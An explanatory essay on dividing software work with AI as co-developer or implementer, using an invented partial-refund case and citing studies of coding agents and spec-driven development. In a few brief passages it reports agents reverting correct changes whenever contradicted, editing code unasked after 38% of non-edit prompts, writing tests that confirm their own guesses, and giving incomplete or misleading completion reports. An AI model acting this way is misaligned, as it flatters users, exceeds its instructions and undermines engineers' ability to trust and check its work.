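# AI as Co-Developer and AI as Implementer: How Dividing Software Work Affects Engineers' Skills and Their Ability to Check Code

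## Two ways of sharing software work with AI

Software engineers now do much of their work with large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code and generate new text and code on request. GitHub Copilot, which came out in June 2021, brought these models into ordinary code editors by suggesting the rest of a line or function as the programmer typed. Later tools answer questions, rewrite whole files, run tests and work unsupervised for long stretches. An engineer can use such a tool as a partner while still working out what to build, and see the code as it develops, or can settle the plan first, leave the building to the tool and see the code when it is finished. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the code is fit to run.

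### The stages of the work, and the tools

Writing code is only part of the job. Engineers start with problem discovery, which means finding out what people need, what constrains a solution and which solutions are possible. They then write a specification, a statement of what the software must do, detailed enough to build from. Implementation turns the specification into code. Checking covers automated tests, reading the code and trying the program out. Maintenance begins at release and often lasts longest, since software has to change with the business around it. Aalto University's *AI Coding Tools and Contemporary Software Engineering*, a course text, argues that AI changes the pace of this work without removing any of it. The stages also feed back into one another. The same text cites Winston Royce's 1970 article on managing large software projects. Royce thought a one-way flow was risky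 and wanted feedback between the phases, although many people remember his article as the origin of the one-way "waterfall" model.

A chat assistant answers questions and offers code, which the engineer must put in place. A coding agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and continues without a human at each step. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 20 students tried both an agent and an older assistant, makes a similar distinction. It describes the assistant as needing constant input to make progress, and the agent as able to take the same actions as a human developer once it has a description of the task.

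| Stage | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problem discovery | Explains concepts, compares options, suggests questions to ask | Also reads the existing code and reports how it behaves today |
| Specification | Drafts a specification from what the engineer types in | Drafts one against the real code and splits it into tasks |
| Implementation | Offers code for the engineer to insert | Edits files across the project, runs them, repairs failures |
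| Checking | Suggests tests, explains error messages | Writes and runs tests, comments on changes |
| Maintenance | Explains old code that the engineer pastes in | Searches the project for a fault and prepares a fix |

Neither can handle all of problem discovery, because some of the facts are in contracts, colleagues' heads and unwritten habits. The columns also overlap in practice. Current editors put chat, inline suggestions and an agent in one window, as Aalto University notes, so it is hard to tell from a product's name how an engineer is working with it.

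### Who decides, and when the engineer looks

Almost every specification leaves open decisions, which are choices that affect the result but that the specification does not settle. We can learn more about how the work is shared by asking who makes these decisions and when the engineer sees the work.

In *co-developer mode*, the engineer works back and forth with AI while still working out the problem and the solution. Decisions come up one at a time, in conversation or in half-finished code, and the engineer makes each one with the AI's suggestions at hand. She sees each small piece of work before the next one builds on it.

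In *implementer mode*, the engineer gives AI a settled plan to carry out and judges the result afterwards. The plan covers only the decisions that someone noticed in advance. The agent settles the rest implicitly in the code it writes, and the engineer first sees those choices in the finished work.

Co-developer and implementer are ways of working, and one tool can serve both. An engineer can talk a design through with a coding agent and approve each edit, then tell the same agent to finish the remaining tasks alone. A chat assistant can also act as an implementer if she pastes in a complete specification and asks for the whole module. In *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming*, the software engineer Cooper quotes the developer Geoffrey Huntley on running an agent in a loop that pauses after each task until a human presses a key. Removing that pause is enough to move the work towards implementer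 mode.

"Vibe coding" is a third way of working with AI. Writers use the term loosely, and Chen and colleagues mention it as a name for describing tasks in ordinary language instead of writing the code. In the stricter sense, a vibe coder accepts generated code without reading it and judges it by whether the program seems to work. The AI writes the code in both vibe coding and implementer mode, but implementer mode includes a plan before the run and an examination of the code afterward. Vibe coding skips the examination and often the plan.

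### An invented case: partial refunds

Suppose an online shop has a payment service that can take a card payment and can refund it in full. The support team asks for partial refunds, so that a customer who sends back one lamp out of three gets a third of the money. The request fits in a sentence, and it contains at least twelve decisions that matter:

1. Rounding: a third of €10.00 is €3.33, and three such refunds leave a cent over.
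2. Ceiling: whether refunds may ever add up to more than the customer paid, for instance as a gesture of goodwill.
3. Simultaneous refunds: what happens when two support workers refund the same payment in the same second.
4. Repeated requests: how the service recognises a request that the shop's software sends twice because the connection dropped.
5. Expired cards: where the money goes if the customer's card no longer works.
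6. Authority: who may issue a refund, up to what amount, and when a second person must approve.
7. Tax: how much of each refund counts as sales tax.
8. Vouchers: whether the money comes off the voucher or the card first when the customer used both.
9. Currency: whether a foreign purchase goes back at the old exchange rate or today's.
10. Time limit: how long after the purchase a refund remains possible.
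11. Disputes: what to do if the customer has already asked the bank to reverse the payment.
12. Records: what the accounts show for a payment that is neither kept nor fully returned.

Simultaneous refunds show how much one of these can matter. Suppose a customer paid €100 and has already been refunded €60. Two support workers each try to refund the remaining €40 at the same time. Each request reads the €60 refunded so far, adds €40, gets €100 and passes the check. Both refunds go out, and the shop has returned €140. A test that sends one request at a time will never expose this fault. A common fix is to lock the payment's record so that the later request has to wait, then reads €100 and fails.

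In co-developer mode, the engineer starts with the one-sentence request and an AI tool open beside the code. She asks how full refunds work now and learns that a status field has two values, "paid" and "refunded". This raises the question of records within minutes, because several monthly reports rely on there being nothing in between. She and the AI sketch a separate table of refunds. Reading the draft, she sees that it checks the total before it writes the refund, and asks what would happen if two requests arrived at once. The AI suggests two fixes, and she chooses the one that uses a lock. A trial with a €10.00 order comes out a cent short, so she asks the finance team about rounding, and they bring up tax. After two days she has come across ten of the twelve questions, all but foreign currency and disputes.

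In implementer mode, she spends the first day away from the code, talking to finance, support and security and writing a four-page specification that settles nine decisions. She gives it to a coding agent and tells it to build the feature, test it and open a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review before they join the main code. The agent edits fourteen files, runs the tests, fixes two failures and finishes within the hour. Her specification didn't cover repeated requests, currency or disputes, but the program still has to handle each of them. It converts foreign payments at today's rate because the existing conversion function returns that rate. The agent's own test checks for the same figure, and every test passes. She then has 900 changed lines to review, including three choices that no person made.

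The figures of ten and nine are invented, and a better instruction would change the second story, since the agent could list its assumptions or stop and ask. A day with finance and security may also teach her more about the business than two days writing code. The difference in timing does carry over to real projects. In co-developer mode, a missed decision can come to light while the code around it is still small and fresh in the engineer's mind, whereas in implementer mode it is found at review, if the reviewer recognises it as a decision.

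Few projects would stay in one mode throughout. In the routine that Cooper recommends, the developer agrees acceptance criteria with the product owner, explores the design in conversation with the agent, reviews the agent's task list, and then watches it code the tasks one by one. This routine begins in co-developer mode and ends close to implementer mode. Engineers also return briefly to co-developer mode when a plan fails partway and they step in to redirect the agent. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months at OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

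### From coders to agents

The division between planning a program and writing it out is older than AI. Cooper follows Yourdon and Constantine's book *Structured Design* in separating four roles. An analyst determines the requirements, and a designer decides how the system fits together. A programmer chooses algorithms and data structures and writes coding specifications, and a coder turns those into statements the machine accepts. In larger organisations of the punched-card era, the programmer and the coder were different people. High-level languages then automated most of the coder's work, and one person did both jobs so routinely that the two words came to mean the same thing. Cooper thinks the coding agent now does the coder's job and helps with research, while the other roles stay with the human.

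The old hand-over from programmer to coder didn't settle every problem before coding began, though. Cooper quotes Herbert Benington, who described the production of large programs in 1956. Benington wrote that coding would ideally be mechanical translation, but that "detailed coding uncovers inconsistencies that require revisions in the coding specifications". A human coder who found an inconsistency could ask the programmer about it. A coding agent may also ask, but it may instead choose an interpretation and continue without asking, which is the main weakness to look for in implementer mode.

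Early research on AI tools found a similar division. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, use Copilot on tasks of 20 to 40 minutes. They distinguish acceleration, in which the programmer knows what to do next and uses the tool to get there faster, from exploration, in which the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses the tool to find options. The programmers moved fluidly between the two. Acceleration usually began once they had broken the task into small, well-understood pieces, and knowing the algorithm seemed to matter more for this than knowing the programming language.

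Programmers also checked suggestions differently in the two modes. When accelerating, they glanced at a suggestion and compared its shape with the code they already had in mind. When exploring, they read line by line and looked up documentation. Participants spent a combined 249 minutes exploring and 105 minutes accelerating. One participant said they understood an unfamiliar library no better afterwards, although they had used it effectively.

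Exploration is a fair early description of co-developer mode, but acceleration only partly matches implementer mode. In both acceleration and implementer mode, the human has already made the decisions. However, accelerating programmers saw each suggestion within seconds, usually a line at a time, and disliked longer ones. One rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. An engineer in implementer mode receives hundreds of lines at once, and it is hard to hold a mental picture of fourteen files to compare that code with.

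Agents brought about that change of scale. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025. Using the company's usage data, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over a tenth of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Agent use has also grown in public code. In *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, Alenezi (2026) cites a collection by Li, Zhang and Hassan of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents wrote across 61,453 projects. Alenezi concludes that work without AI, work with assistants and work with agents now coexist, and that the balance is shifting gradually.

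### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how much an agent can take on by its *time horizon*, the time skilled humans need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time human experts take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant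 to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that this update included tasks that take people far longer, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The trend is more trustworthy than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

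The time horizon measures implementer mode in nearly ideal conditions, so an eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do eight hours of an experienced engineer's daily work. METR explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can score, and that the human times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. If partial refunds were such a task, all twelve decisions would already be made, and each would have a test.

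The models are weaker at tasks where success is harder to define, but they are improving. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rates the designs of newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Figures from everyday work are consistent with this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for the research tasks its staff delegate. In October, agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success also varied widely by kind of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved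 writing the code that runs and serves finished models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

Agents can already do most of the typing and much of the testing, and their share is growing fast. Engineers still identify and make the decisions before the code is written, and judge the code afterwards. Judging code requires a sense of how programs go wrong, which engineers have mostly acquired by writing code, breaking it and repairing it. As agents take over more of that practice, do engineers still develop and keep the skills they need to judge code?

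## Working with AI while the problem is still unclear

Nobody can judge whether code is correct until someone has worked out what it should do. In co-developer mode, the engineer works this out in a loop. She states a guess about the problem or its solution, and the AI questions it or proposes alternatives. Together they build a quick, rough prototype that only has to answer a question. The prototype exposes a constraint, the requirement changes, and she starts again with a better guess.

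### One turn of the loop

In the refund case, her first guess is that a partial refund sends part of the money back to the customer's card. The AI finds the two-value status field, and also that the existing refund function cancels the whole payment and never calculates an amount. She now knows from the code that the job is bigger than adding a number to a form.

She and the AI write a prototype in twenty minutes and try it on test orders. The first two work. In the third, a customer buys three lamps at €30 each, paying €70 with a voucher and €20 by card. When the customer returns one lamp, the prototype requests a €30 card refund, and the card company refuses because it charged only €20. Nobody had decided how to divide a partial refund between a voucher and a card. Full refunds didn't require that decision, since each payment was returned the way it was made.

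The AI proposes three refund rules: card first, voucher first, or a split in proportion to the two payments. The engineer drops the proportional split because it would create rounding errors on both sides. The finance team drops card first because customers could then turn gift vouchers into cash by buying things and returning them. The requirement changes from "send the money to the card" to "restore the voucher, then refund the card", and the next turn starts from the new requirement. If the customer returns the other two lamps one at a time, the second €30 also goes to the voucher, but the third is split, with €10 going to the voucher and €20 to the card. The service must therefore store how much of each payment it has already refunded. When someone suggests a year later that refunds should go to the card, the engineer can explain which rules the team rejected and why.

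A plan can look sound until someone writes the code. In *ChatGPT*, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026) watched ten advanced students extend an unfamiliar program. One asked ChatGPT for a change and, separately, for the reasoning behind it, and was satisfied with the answer. The flaw appeared only when the code editor marked some of the new code as a problem.

Drafts may also remind engineers of things they already know. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 professional developers at Microsoft using a coding agent. They counted how many prompts contained expert knowledge, meaning facts about the implementation or the project's conventions that the agent couldn't have got from the task description or test logs. Developers included it in 49% of the prompts that asked for a new change and 65% of those that asked the agent to revise one. Kumar and colleagues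 compare this to how good managers leave the details open and then give feedback. Another possible explanation is that people only notice what they know when they see a mistake in a draft.

### Having the AI ask the questions

The engineer could have discovered the voucher question before anyone wrote code by telling the AI to read the payment service, look for anything the request didn't settle, and ask her about it one question at a time. The AI would have found that an order can have two payments and asked which one a partial refund should reduce. She wouldn't have known, so she would have asked finance that morning, without waiting for a test to fail. Because the currency conversion function is in the code, the AI might also have asked about foreign currency, which two days of prototyping missed. It couldn't have raised finance's worry about gift vouchers if nobody had written that down.

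Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much such questions help an agent. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave the coding agent an incomplete request. A second AI played the client and answered from the complete requirements. A task counted as solved only if the finished software passed every acceptance test. They ran two of their models under four conditions:

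| What the agent had to work with | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions first, then coding alone | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a great deal, but the agents stopped too soon. Across all nine models that Li and colleagues tested, the typical interview ended when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. An engineer who uses AI as an interviewer therefore shouldn't let it decide when to end the interview. She should also have it repeat the requirements back, because the agents misdescribed 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

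The second row of the table seems to count against co-developer mode, since agents that could keep asking questions while they coded did much worse than agents that asked everything first. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. However, their simulated client had every answer from the start, so a prototype could not have revealed anything new. In the refund case, nobody had thought about vouchers until the card company refused. The two models were also among the weakest of the nine. I still think the result is a reason to settle early any question somebody can already answer, and to use prototypes for the rest. When a requirement changes, the engineer can have the AI rewrite the whole list of requirements before it changes the code again.

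Questions take time too, and many aren't worth asking. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that filters them by generating programs for the alternative answers to a question and checking whether the programs behave differently. An engineer can do a rough version of this by asking the AI what would change in the software under each answer, and skipping the question if nothing would.

Developers seem to want this kind of partner. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. One file included instructions to offer two to four suggested answers with every question and not to ask about anything the agent could find out with its own tools. Another included an instruction to challenge ambiguous or poor requests and explain the trade-offs. One of 15 experienced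 engineers interviewed wanted the agent to notice when it lacked information, lay out two scenarios and ask which to choose. The paper also analysed 488 prompts to a prototyping tool, where users more often asked for explanations and invited the AI to brainstorm. However, some of the instruction files called for the agent to infer what the user meant and carry on. All of this evidence comes from one company, and it shows what developers ask for, which may differ from what works.

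People tend to bring in AI after someone has framed the problem. In interviews for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson, 2026), 13 software professionals from four companies said they used AI to compare designs, generate code and fix errors, but they rarely mentioned it in connection with finding out what users need. This may be partly because the sample had no product managers. Still, an engineer who brings in AI only to compare solutions has skipped the part of the loop where the voucher question would have come up.

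The people who can answer such questions are often coworkers. Some participants told Ribeiro and colleagues that they now ask AI where they used to ask a teammate, and one with 14 years of experience thought people learned less from each other as a result. Others described group discussions in which someone opens an AI chat and everyone reacts to its answers. For problem discovery, this looks much better, because the person from finance is in the room when the AI makes a wrong assumption about vouchers. But these accounts are individual impressions, and nobody observed the meetings.

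### Small steps against one large request

Kumar and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between working step by step and handing over the whole problem. In sessions of about an hour, developers tackled 33 open issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had already contributed to. Some developers asked the agent to solve the entire issue at once. Others split the issue into parts and moved on only when they were satisfied with the current part.

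Developers who worked incrementally succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over everything at once. They also used more prompts, averaging 11.0 per issue compared with 7.0. An issue counted as a success if the developer was happy enough with the code to submit it, even if some configuration or tests remained.

The developers chose their own strategies, so the strategy may not explain the whole difference. One said they handed over self-contained issues and guided the agent through more complicated ones. If others did the same, the incremental group had the harder issues, and the true advantage of working incrementally is larger than the measured one. But the incremental group also read the existing code themselves more often (in 15 of 18 issues, against 9 of 15), and perhaps careful people succeed however they use the agent. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance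 tests and warn against generalising from so few cases.

The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Current agents would complete far more of these issues in one go, so the 38% is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. I expect small steps to keep their advantage longest where the difficulty is an undecided requirement. Even if a stronger model writes better code, someone still has to notice when that code implements the wrong refund rule.

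*Sharp Tools* has other signs that the developer's own contribution matters. Developers succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they gave the agent expert knowledge, and on 2 of the 7 where they gave none. They succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some code by hand, and on 5 of the 15 where they wrote none. Again, the cause could run the other way, since developers may be more willing to finish a patch by hand when it nearly works.

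Anderson and colleagues observed students working on a less familiar problem. The students had up to three hours to repair user registration in a 35,000-line program that none of them had seen before. Five could use ChatGPT and the web, and five could use only the web. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, one more success or failure changes a group's completion rate by 20 percentage points.

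How the students worked is more informative than the totals. The fastest student, who didn't use AI, first tried out the running program and traced what happened when a user registered, and finished in 29 minutes. Two of the three who finished with ChatGPT took suggestions from it but wrote the code themselves. One of them broke the task down carefully and used 38 prompts. Another student, who started giving ChatGPT instructions almost immediately and left most of the code to it, never finished. All five students without AI outlined their steps before changing anything. Of the five with ChatGPT, only one did so, two had ChatGPT make the plan, and two never made an outline. In this study at least, AI replaced some of the planning that a co-developer loop depends on.

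Outside the laboratory, developers already refine tasks gradually as they work with AI. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises an analysis of 11,579 real sessions, which found that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start.

### Where the loop breaks

People can end up keeping the basic approach of an AI's first draft even as they revise it. Psychologists call the pull of a first idea anchoring, and design researchers use the term design fixation when people keep reproducing an example they have seen. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) reports that people who designed health displays with AI often changed or corrected parts of what it generated but kept the underlying structure. The developers in *Sharp Tools* behaved similarly. About half of their requests for code were for repairs to an earlier change, yet they returned to an earlier point in the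 conversation in only 15% of the issues.

For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers for an hour each and judged that 76 of the developers' 808 AI-related actions involved fixation. Fixation includes clinging to one's own first assumption as well as the AI's. One developer kept rerunning code that ChatGPT had written and blamed the environment, when the actual problem was a wrong file path. The developers later undid or discarded 43% of the 76 actions, compared with 29% of AI-related actions overall.

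Evidence from design work is mixed. *FocusGen* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who used AI image generators produced fewer and less varied ideas than people who used traditional sources of inspiration. But *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) reports that surprising suggestions from AI led designers to question their assumptions. In that system, the designer first chose a range to explore, and the AI then made suggestions within it. Perhaps AI suggestions help more once people have some ideas of their own.

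An engineer is showing signs of fixation when she is correcting the same draft for the third time and can't name an alternative she rejected. The best response is to go back to the point before the draft and ask for two or three structurally different approaches, and when each would be the right choice. In the refund case, these might be a new refund table, an extra field on the payment, and a negative payment. She should compare them before refining any. It also helps to sketch her own answer before asking. Developers surveyed by Zhou and colleagues recommended both habits, but the study did not test them.

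It is hard to notice when an AI agrees too easily, because agreement feels like progress. A developer in *Sharp Tools* lost confidence in the agent because it reverted a change whenever they said the change was wrong. An engineer can spot this problem when the AI abandons its position even though she has given it no new facts. She should then ask an open question instead of stating her conclusion. Another developer in the same study asked whether a change might have negative consequences. The agent solved the issue and also found some unnecessary checks in the code that the developer hadn't known about.

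An engineer and an AI can share a misunderstanding. One of Anderson's students gave ChatGPT a piece of code, ChatGPT misidentified which part of the system it belonged to, and the student built on the mistake. When an error appeared later, the student asked about it in several ways but stayed stuck for an hour, because every question rested on the same misunderstanding. More conversation won't help in this situation, and the engineer needs evidence from outside it, such as a log of what the program calls, or a new chat that includes the error and the relevant files but not the engineer's theory about them. The AI can also be right when the engineer disagrees. ChatGPT repeated correct advice to another student over several messages until the student understood it, so it is worth testing an AI's claim before overruling it.

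In a long exchange, the engineer can end up doing little more than passing messages. *Programming by Chat* (2026) found that developers rarely described the cause of a fault to the AI and often wrote only something like "still not working". This saves effort if the next attempt works, but if it doesn't, the engineer has learned nothing from the failure. That is consistent with the low quiz scores of people who debugged by repeatedly querying AI. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) also reports that engineers' mental engagement with coding agents, by their own ratings, fell as a task went on.

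She can recognise this state by rereading her last few messages. If they describe symptoms but offer no guesses about the cause, she has left all the diagnosis to the AI. She should close the chat for ten minutes, write down what she believes is happening, and choose one observation that would prove her wrong. One of Anderson's students spent half an hour following ChatGPT's instructions for connecting a debugging tool, then gave up on it, printed a few values from the running program instead, and finished just before time ran out.

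Working back and forth with an agent takes a lot of attention, even when it goes well. The developers in *Sharp Tools* watched the agent work after 84% of their prompts, although the editor let them do other work meanwhile. One developer who edited the code at the same time found that the agent had duplicated part of the fix. Five developers complained about long explanations, and one of them searched the web for a link that was already in the agent's reply. The agent also changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for any change, which is especially annoying when the engineer is only trying to think through a question.

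When an engineer starts skimming the AI's replies, or finds edits she didn't request, she should tell it to keep its answers to a few sentences and not to edit files until she asks. If the last several rounds of discussion haven't changed a requirement or ruled out an option, she probably no longer needs to discuss the problem. She can write down the decisions and the reasons for them, then let the agent implement them.

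## Handing AI a finished plan

A list of decisions and the reasons for them is already most of a specification. Once the engineer completes the specification and hands it to a coding agent, she can influence the result only through what she wrote and what she accepts or sends back.

### From specification to acceptance

The specification for partial refunds describes the required behaviour: a refund restores the voucher before any money goes to the card, refunds never total more than the customer paid, and a second person approves any refund above €200. It also limits what the agent may change, for example by excluding the monthly reports.

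Acceptance tests turn this behaviour into examples with known answers. For the order of three lamps, the engineer writes that returning two puts €60 back on the voucher and nothing on the card, and that returning the third brings the totals to €70 on the voucher and €20 on the card. Another example says that when two refund requests for the last €40 arrive together, exactly one succeeds. Writing the examples also exposes gaps, because she can't fill in the expected amount for a foreign order until someone has chosen an exchange rate.

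The agent then usually drafts a list of tasks, such as building a table of refunds, the calculation, the lock and the support team's screen. Each task should be small enough to test by itself. The engineer compares the list with the specification to find requirements that have no task, which will probably be left out, and tasks that nobody asked for.

The agent works through the tasks one by one, editing and testing until the tests pass or it gives up. The tests are its only source of correction, so a wrong choice that no test covers stays in the code. If the agent writes the missing test itself, as it did for the exchange rate, the test is based on the same guess as the code.

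When the agent finishes, it reports what it changed, which tests it ran and perhaps what it assumed. These reports can be incomplete or misleading, so the engineer still has to check the results herself. She then accepts the work, sends it back with corrections, or changes the plan.

Engineers disagree about how much of the code she should read at this point. InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven't Sped up Delivery* describes the view of Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel company Agoda. He thinks reading every line is impossible when agents produce thousands of lines an hour, but shipping unread code is too fragile for systems with many users. He prefers a "grey box", in which people write a precise specification and then check evidence that the software meets it, without inspecting every line. The engineer who approves the change remains fully responsible for it. This approach makes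 the acceptance tests very important, but they can only cover decisions that somebody noticed.

### Plan modes and spec-driven development

Coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code, proposes a series of steps and waits for approval before editing anything. Spec-driven development goes further and keeps the plan in files. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, defined it as writing a specification before writing code with AI, and warned that the term's meaning was still changing. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, named three levels of rigour. Roughly, a spec-first team writes the specification before the code, a spec-anchored team also keeps it up to date alongside the code, and a spec-as-source team treats it as the source from which agents regenerate the code.

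GitHub's Spec Kit is a popular tool for this. Liberty (2026) explains in *GitHub Spec Kit* that the tool produces a "constitution" file and separate files for the specification, the technical plan and the tasks. Agents can draft all of these in minutes, which removes much of the work that used to put teams off writing specifications.

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared what the makers of these tools recommend with what people do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 266 active projects from a collection of 470,795 specification files on GitHub.

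Most practitioners used spec-driven development mainly for large new features and skipped it for small fixes, prototypes and emergencies. Most toolmakers wanted specifications to describe what to build but not how to build it, yet an AI model that judged a sample of the files found implementation detail in 77.6% of them. Some users added detail where they didn't trust the agent, or where it lacked information about the company's internal systems. But a specification that names particular functions and library versions goes out of date whenever someone reorganises the code, even if the software still behaves the same way.

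Most users read the specifications only partially or had other agents review them, and nearly everyone relied mainly on tests that agents had written. This undermines the plan's purpose, because if one agent drafts the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and they will still match. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that most participants who set acceptance criteria or reviewed the agent's tests didn't describe verification as a problem. The researchers couldn't show that these habits prevented faults, but an engineer with an hour to spare would probably do better spending it on the acceptance criteria than on the rest of the document.

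Code can also differ from its specification for two reasons. The agent may not follow the specification, for example by making a login session expire after 60 minutes instead of 30. Or the team may later decide on 60 minutes and change the code without updating the specification. An automatic check can detect the mismatch in both cases, but a person has to decide which number is right.

Most participants thought specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that compared the two approaches reported on Reddit that spec-driven runs took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The team couldn't prove that the code was any better. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from developers having to work out their goals before delegating.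 They propose testing this by comparing agents that receive the developer's specification, agents that aren't shown the specification the developer wrote, and agents whose developer wrote none. If the first two groups did equally well, any advantage over the third would come from writing the specification.

Nadeem (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Plan mode is dead*, after building a coding app around planning and seeing that approach fail. Nadeem thinks better models are quickly removing the need for precise instructions, while people increasingly need to understand what they are building. In Nadeem's view, plan modes serve that second need badly, especially when someone runs many agents at once. This is one toolmaker's experience, and the two needs are harder to separate than Nadeem suggests. For example, a precise instruction to restore the voucher first also records a business decision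 that somebody would still have to give a better model.

### Why the plan always has gaps

Some decisions are missing from a specification because nobody has faced them yet. The finance team had no rule for splitting a refund between a voucher and a card until a prototype failed. Others are unwritten habits. For example, the support team may always wait before refunding a customer who has complained to the bank. Still others depend on existing code, because a new feature has to fit functions and data that the plan's author hasn't read.

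A decision that looks settled can leave others open. If the specification allows refunds "within 30 days", the agent must still choose whether to count from the order, the payment or the delivery, and which time zone determines when the last day ends. Whichever reading it chooses, it can check its work against the specification and find it correct.

The engineer could keep adding sentences, but a document that settled every choice would have to be about as precise as the program itself. Agarwal and colleagues report that in existing systems a specification can become larger than the code. She would then be programming in ordinary language, which no computer can check strictly. So she has to stop somewhere, and the agent makes the remaining decisions unless it asks her.

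### What a fuller plan or a better model buys

The engineer's plan settled nine of the twelve refund decisions, leaving the agent to guess how to handle repeated requests, currency and disputes. If each guess has a 70% chance of being correct, and the guesses are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.7³, or about 34%. The chance of at least one wrong choice is therefore about 66%.

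If a plan leaves *k* decisions open and the AI has a probability *p* of guessing each one correctly, the chance of at least one wrong choice is 1 − *p*ᵏ. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* for real projects.

| Decisions left open | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88% | 74% | 47% | 26% |
| 3 | 66% | 49% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 51% | 36% | 19% | 10% |
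| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Settling one more decision lowers the risk from 66% to 51%. A better model would have to guess correctly about 79% of the time to achieve the same with three decisions open. Settling two decisions instead of one lowers the risk to 30%, which a model could match only by guessing correctly about 89% of the time. On a small feature, a conversation with the finance team may therefore reduce the risk as much as a new generation of models. On a large feature, the engineer can't find every decision, so she needs both the conversations and a better model. With thirty decisions open, even a model that guesses correctly 95% of the time makes at least one wrong choice in 79% of projects.

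The guesses probably aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands how the shop handles money may get all three decisions wrong. With *p* at 0.7, the risk of at least one wrong guess could be as low as 30%, if the mistakes always coincide, or as high as 90%, if they never do. The nine decisions the plan settles can also be wrong. If each has a 97% chance of being right, there is a 24% chance that at least one is wrong before the agent starts.

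A better model also won't improve every guess equally. A strong model is likely to know the well-known way to handle repeated requests, which is to give each request a unique number and ignore any number the service has already processed. But it can't work out from general knowledge whether this particular shop refunds at the old exchange rate.

The mistakes also differ in cost. The wrong exchange rate may lose a few cents on a €30 refund, while a repeated request that the service doesn't recognise as a repeat loses the whole €30. If the shop refunds a customer and the bank then reverses the same payment, the shop pays twice. An engineer short of time should settle currency last, even though the formula treats all three alike.

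The experiment by Li and colleagues showed how much complete requirements can help, but even with them, the agents failed at least a quarter of the tasks.

### Learning the design by building it

In 1986, long before coding agents, David Parnas and Paul Clements argued in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* that nobody really derives a program step by step from finished requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want and can't describe everything they do know. Designers discover many of the facts they need only during implementation, and some of those facts force them to revisit earlier decisions. Even with all the facts, people make mistakes because there are too many details to keep in mind. The requirements also change before the work is done.

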